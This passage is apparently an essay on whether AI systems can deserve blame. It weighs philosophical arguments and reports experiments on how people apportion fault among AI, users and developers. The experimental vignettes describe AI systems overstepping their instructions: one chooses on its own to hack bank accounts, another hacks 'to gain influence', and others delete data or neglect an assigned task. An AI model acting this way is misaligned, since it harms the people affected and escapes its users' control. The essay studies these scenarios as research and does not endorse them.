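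The last use comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is, roughly, to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to change one's attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household that relies on an AI system to plan the staff's work. For a long time the system puts this task first, as the household trained it to, but then it starts to neglect the planning and search for bargains online instead. The household stops trusting it and orders a new one. Altehenger and Menges compare this with withdrawing a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident, which Scanlon counts as a form of blame.

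Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies are too different from AI systems to serve as a model for holding AI systems responsible. Altehenger and Menges need a weaker comparison, since they claim only that we can adjust our relationships with both. But we also stop relying on a car with failing brakes, and nobody would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges could fairly answer that the planning system had the wrong priorities, whereas brakes have none. But then the case for blaming the system depends again on whether it really wants anything.

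### A partner who cannot answer

Many philosophers think blame is mainly a way of starting a conversation. If a friend tells a mean joke about you and you tell her that it hurt, she can explain herself, see how the joke looked to you, and ask for your forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges cite Michael McKenna and Miranda Fricker for this view of what blame offers the person at fault. If that exchange is blame's main purpose, blaming a machine that can neither answer nor feel sorry seems pointless.

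Altehenger and Menges accepted in 2024 that AI systems were poor conversation partners. Even a system's designers often couldn't tell why it had reached its decision, and it was unclear whether a chatbot could ask for forgiveness. Language models are more fluent now, though they may not be sincere.

They reply that blame can start a conversation among the rest of us. Discussing the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago helps us see what was wrong with them and avoid doing anything similar. People could discuss the self-driving car's priorities in the same way.

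The reply shows that the conversation is worth having, but not that we have to blame the car. Pedestrians could have much the same discussion about the company that chose those priorities, and the company can answer. The robot waiter is a more persuasive case, because its manufacturer isn't in the restaurant and the customers the robot ignored need support now.

### Blame that does not fit

As with scolding Abegail on the train, the good effects of blaming an AI system don't show that it deserves blame. Altehenger and Menges agree, and say that blaming an AI system is fully appropriate only if it is blameworthy. They claim that the benefits give us a reason to blame such systems, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

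They add that even if no machine is ever blameworthy, one of the main objections to blaming the innocent doesn't apply to machines. Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts her, so if blame can't hurt a machine, it does the machine no injustice.

Blaming a machine is still mistaken, because it treats the machine as having a fault that it lacks. This could also spoil some of the benefits. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is a useful signal because it is nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. Someone who has concluded that a robot waiter is no more to blame than a jammed door would have to fake her indignation. She could sincerely say that the customers deserve better, but that wouldn't be blaming the robot.

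### The convenient scapegoat

Blaming a machine that isn't at fault may also help those who are. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that it is a tool built by people with interests of their own, and makes it easier for those people to escape responsibility. Ungless and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from outcomes it is responsible for. They think Air Canada attempted this after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. It didn't work, because the ruling held the airline just as responsible for what its chatbot told people as for what was on its website.

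Altehenger and Menges agree that blaming a machine could distract people from the real culprit, and that this danger may outweigh the reason to blame the machine. But they reply that sometimes there is no other culprit, and sometimes the culprit is out of reach and the victim needs someone to speak up at once.

The second point assumes that we can tell when nobody else is to blame, and a company has a strong incentive to persuade us that nobody else is. The first point leaves open how often blaming the machine protects its makers, which experiments can help to answer.

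### The AI that robbed a bank

Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes five experiments in which British and American participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100. In the first, with 50 people, the AI got 78.4 for hacking bank accounts and the user got 45 for asking it to make money.

The later experiments varied who chose the crime, swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and added the company that developed the system. The table gives average ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number.

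| What happened | Blame for the human user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| The AI hacked the bank to gain influence, without instructions | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| The AI told the human to hack the bank, and he did | 87 | 57 | not in the story |
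| The AI told the human to make money, and he chose to hack the bank | 94 | 26 | not in the story |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked for money, and the developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Blame depended on more than who carried out the crime. When a user ordered an AI to hack a bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI. But a man who hacked the bank on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a man. Participants seem to have treated an order as a partial excuse for the AI but no excuse for the man, perhaps because they thought he could easily have refused.

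Participants appear to have been rating, at least in part, how free the AI was to do something else, and not only how little it cared. An AI that robs people when told to gives their savings no more weight than one that comes up with the robbery on its own. If participants had been rating only indifference, the two should have had similar scores, but the obedient AI scored 27 points lower.

The last two rows are relevant to the scapegoat worry. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, the developer received more blame than either the AI or the user. Adding the developer made no significant difference to the AI's rating. The user's rating fell from 50 to 36 when he had only asked for money, but didn't fall when he had ordered the hacking. That drop is only just statistically significant, and the ratings come from separate groups who read somewhat different stories.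 One difference is that the user in the developer version went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his rating.

So people who blame an AI can also blame the company behind it, and blame it more. This is only partly reassuring, because participants read that an investigation had exposed the developer's negligence, whereas a company that wants a scapegoat will try to hide its own role. Participants who read the versions without a developer had no opportunity to blame one.

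The user may benefit more than the developer from the presence of a machine. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had again asked only for money. His blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system, though he had done the same thing in both versions.

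### Where the blame goes without the machine

A direct test of the scapegoat worry would compare how much people blame a company when they can and can't also blame its AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each juror considered two of four stories about accidental harm, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

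About 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Three of them illustrate how jurors later reassigned this fault. They considered a manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. At first, all three assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI.

The first juror then moved all of the AI's share to the company, making the division 10, 55 and 35. The second kept the other three shares in proportion. The company had 40 of the 85 points that didn't belong to the AI, or 47 per cent, so the new division was 12, 47 and 41. The third juror chose 25, 30 and 45. This gave the company less blame than its original 40, even though there were 15 points to reassign, and gave the author much more.

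If the company ought to take over the whole of its AI's share of the blame, then in the second and third cases some of that share went to the wrong people. By this standard, the victim, the user or both wrongly received some of the AI's share in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI (73 per cent). But jurors like the second may only have been keeping everyone else's shares in proportion. The victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent).

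These results only partly fit the scapegoat worry. If blaming the AI had spared only the company, jurors should have given the company all of the AI's share once they could no longer blame the AI. Often they didn't, so some of the AI's share was blame they would otherwise have put on users and victims. The design also guarantees that blaming the AI lowers someone else's share, because the shares have to add up to 100. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, each party had its own scale, so participants could blame one party without blaming the others less.

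Jurors faulted the AI more often in the two stories where the company had helped cause the harm (about 40 and 37 per cent of verdicts) than in the two where it hadn't (16 and 10 per cent). This may be a sign that people blame a machine along with its makers rather than instead of them, but it also means that jurors assigned fault to the AI mostly when there was a company to protect. One juror gave an AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

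The results give little support to Wasserziehr's suggestion that humanising AI lets companies escape blame. Jurors who thought that the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, and both could be due to chance. A company might still increase blame for its product by presenting it as a person.

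In a real American trial, jurors have to leave the AI out, as these jurors did the second time. They may then shift its share of the blame to a user who has no money, or to the victim, who receives less compensation as a result. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover all the compensation due to them from any negligent company or user involved. This would help when the blame shifts to a user without money, but not when it shifts to the victim. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, it shifted only to the victim.

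### What people think the machine wanted

None of this directly shows what people thought about the machines' motives. Carro and Lagnado asked about causation, blame, whether each party could have foreseen the losses, and what would have happened without that party. They didn't ask what the AI wanted or cared about, though about a quarter of participants' written explanations in the first experiment mentioned intention or foresight.

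Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors a "lack-of-care" test, and one juror wrote that the developer and the AI "both showed lack of care". In the law of negligence, "care" means taking precautions, so the juror's comment is not necessarily a judgment about good will. A surgeon who loves her patients can still fail to take precautions.

An older experiment measured perceived motives more directly. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and he either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions many people fell ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew he would pollute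 the water, wanted to, and did so intentionally.

Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. They didn't seem to mean this figuratively. When they could choose between saying that Jarvis knew, "knew", was aware, or only had information, they didn't prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot.

Knowledge made by far the largest difference to blame. Yet even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants on average tended to disagree that he wanted it. We would expect this if they blamed him for not minding, since he presumably wanted a better harvest and accepted the pollution as a side effect. But they might also have blamed him for knowingly doing something dangerous, whatever he felt about it. Stuart and Kneer asked whether Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, which would be ill will. To measure indifference, they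 would have needed to ask how much he cared about the people who drank it.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. Oddly, they also blamed a robot that knew of the danger less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that actual harm makes people look for a human to blame. If so, people have some natural resistance to scapegoating machines, but they didn't ask participants whom else they blamed. The effect was small, and Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI heavily for a harm that did occur. If the effect is real, letting robots learn from blame could be dangerous, because a robot would be blamed less for taking a risk that hurt people than for taking one that turned out well.

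### Whether people's reactions decide the matter

What we can learn about blameworthiness from these ratings depends on an older dispute, which Oimann and Tollon see behind much of the debate about responsibility gaps. Some philosophers think that certain facts about an agent, such as how much control it had, make it responsible, and that our resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. Others, who often take themselves to be following Strawson, think that nothing makes an agent responsible apart from our practice of holding it responsible through responses like resentment. Oimann and Tollon put Sparrow in the first group and Tigard in the second.

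Evidence that people blame robots is a problem both for those who think our reactions respond to responsibility that already exists and for those who think our reactions make agents responsible. If the first group thinks robots aren't responsible, it has to explain why so many people react as if they were. The second group has a bigger problem, because its view makes it hard to avoid the conclusion that robots are responsible.

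Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from our practices and accepts a conclusion of this kind. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, though not a moral one. Gogoshin argues that blame works mainly by conditioning behaviour in this way, so a robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet the standard we actually apply in practice. But we respond to more than behaviour, since we treat Abegail and Babila differently because of why they stepped on your foot. Gogoshin can fairly answer that we have to infer motives from what people do, but this limits our evidence and doesn't show that we are judging only behaviour.

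The second group also has to avoid letting how most people react decide who is responsible. Toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. The usual solution is to count only *fitting* reactions. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who sees a long brown shape in the water and takes it for a snake. Her fear is reasonable, but it doesn't fit, because the shape is a piece of wood. If only fitting reactions count, a survey can't settle who is responsible, because even an average blame rating of 78 might reflect blame that doesn't fit.

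Oimann and Tollon suggest that McKenna's theory could bring the two groups together, because it treats being responsible and holding someone responsible as depending on each other. Even under such a theory, we would have to check whether a reaction rested on a mistake about the machine.

The argument about Tesber belongs with the first group, since it derives the taxi's blameworthiness from what the taxi wants and doesn't want. People's ratings, high or low, therefore can't settle whether it is right. But Altehenger and colleagues also say that they mean blameworthiness in an everyday sense, and ordinary people's judgments are relevant to that. Researchers could usefully describe two taxis that kill a man in the same way, one because it gave his life no weight and the other because it mistook him for a shadow. They could then ask people how much each taxi cared, whether "ruthless" is the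 right word for it, and, separately, whether anyone should be angry with it.
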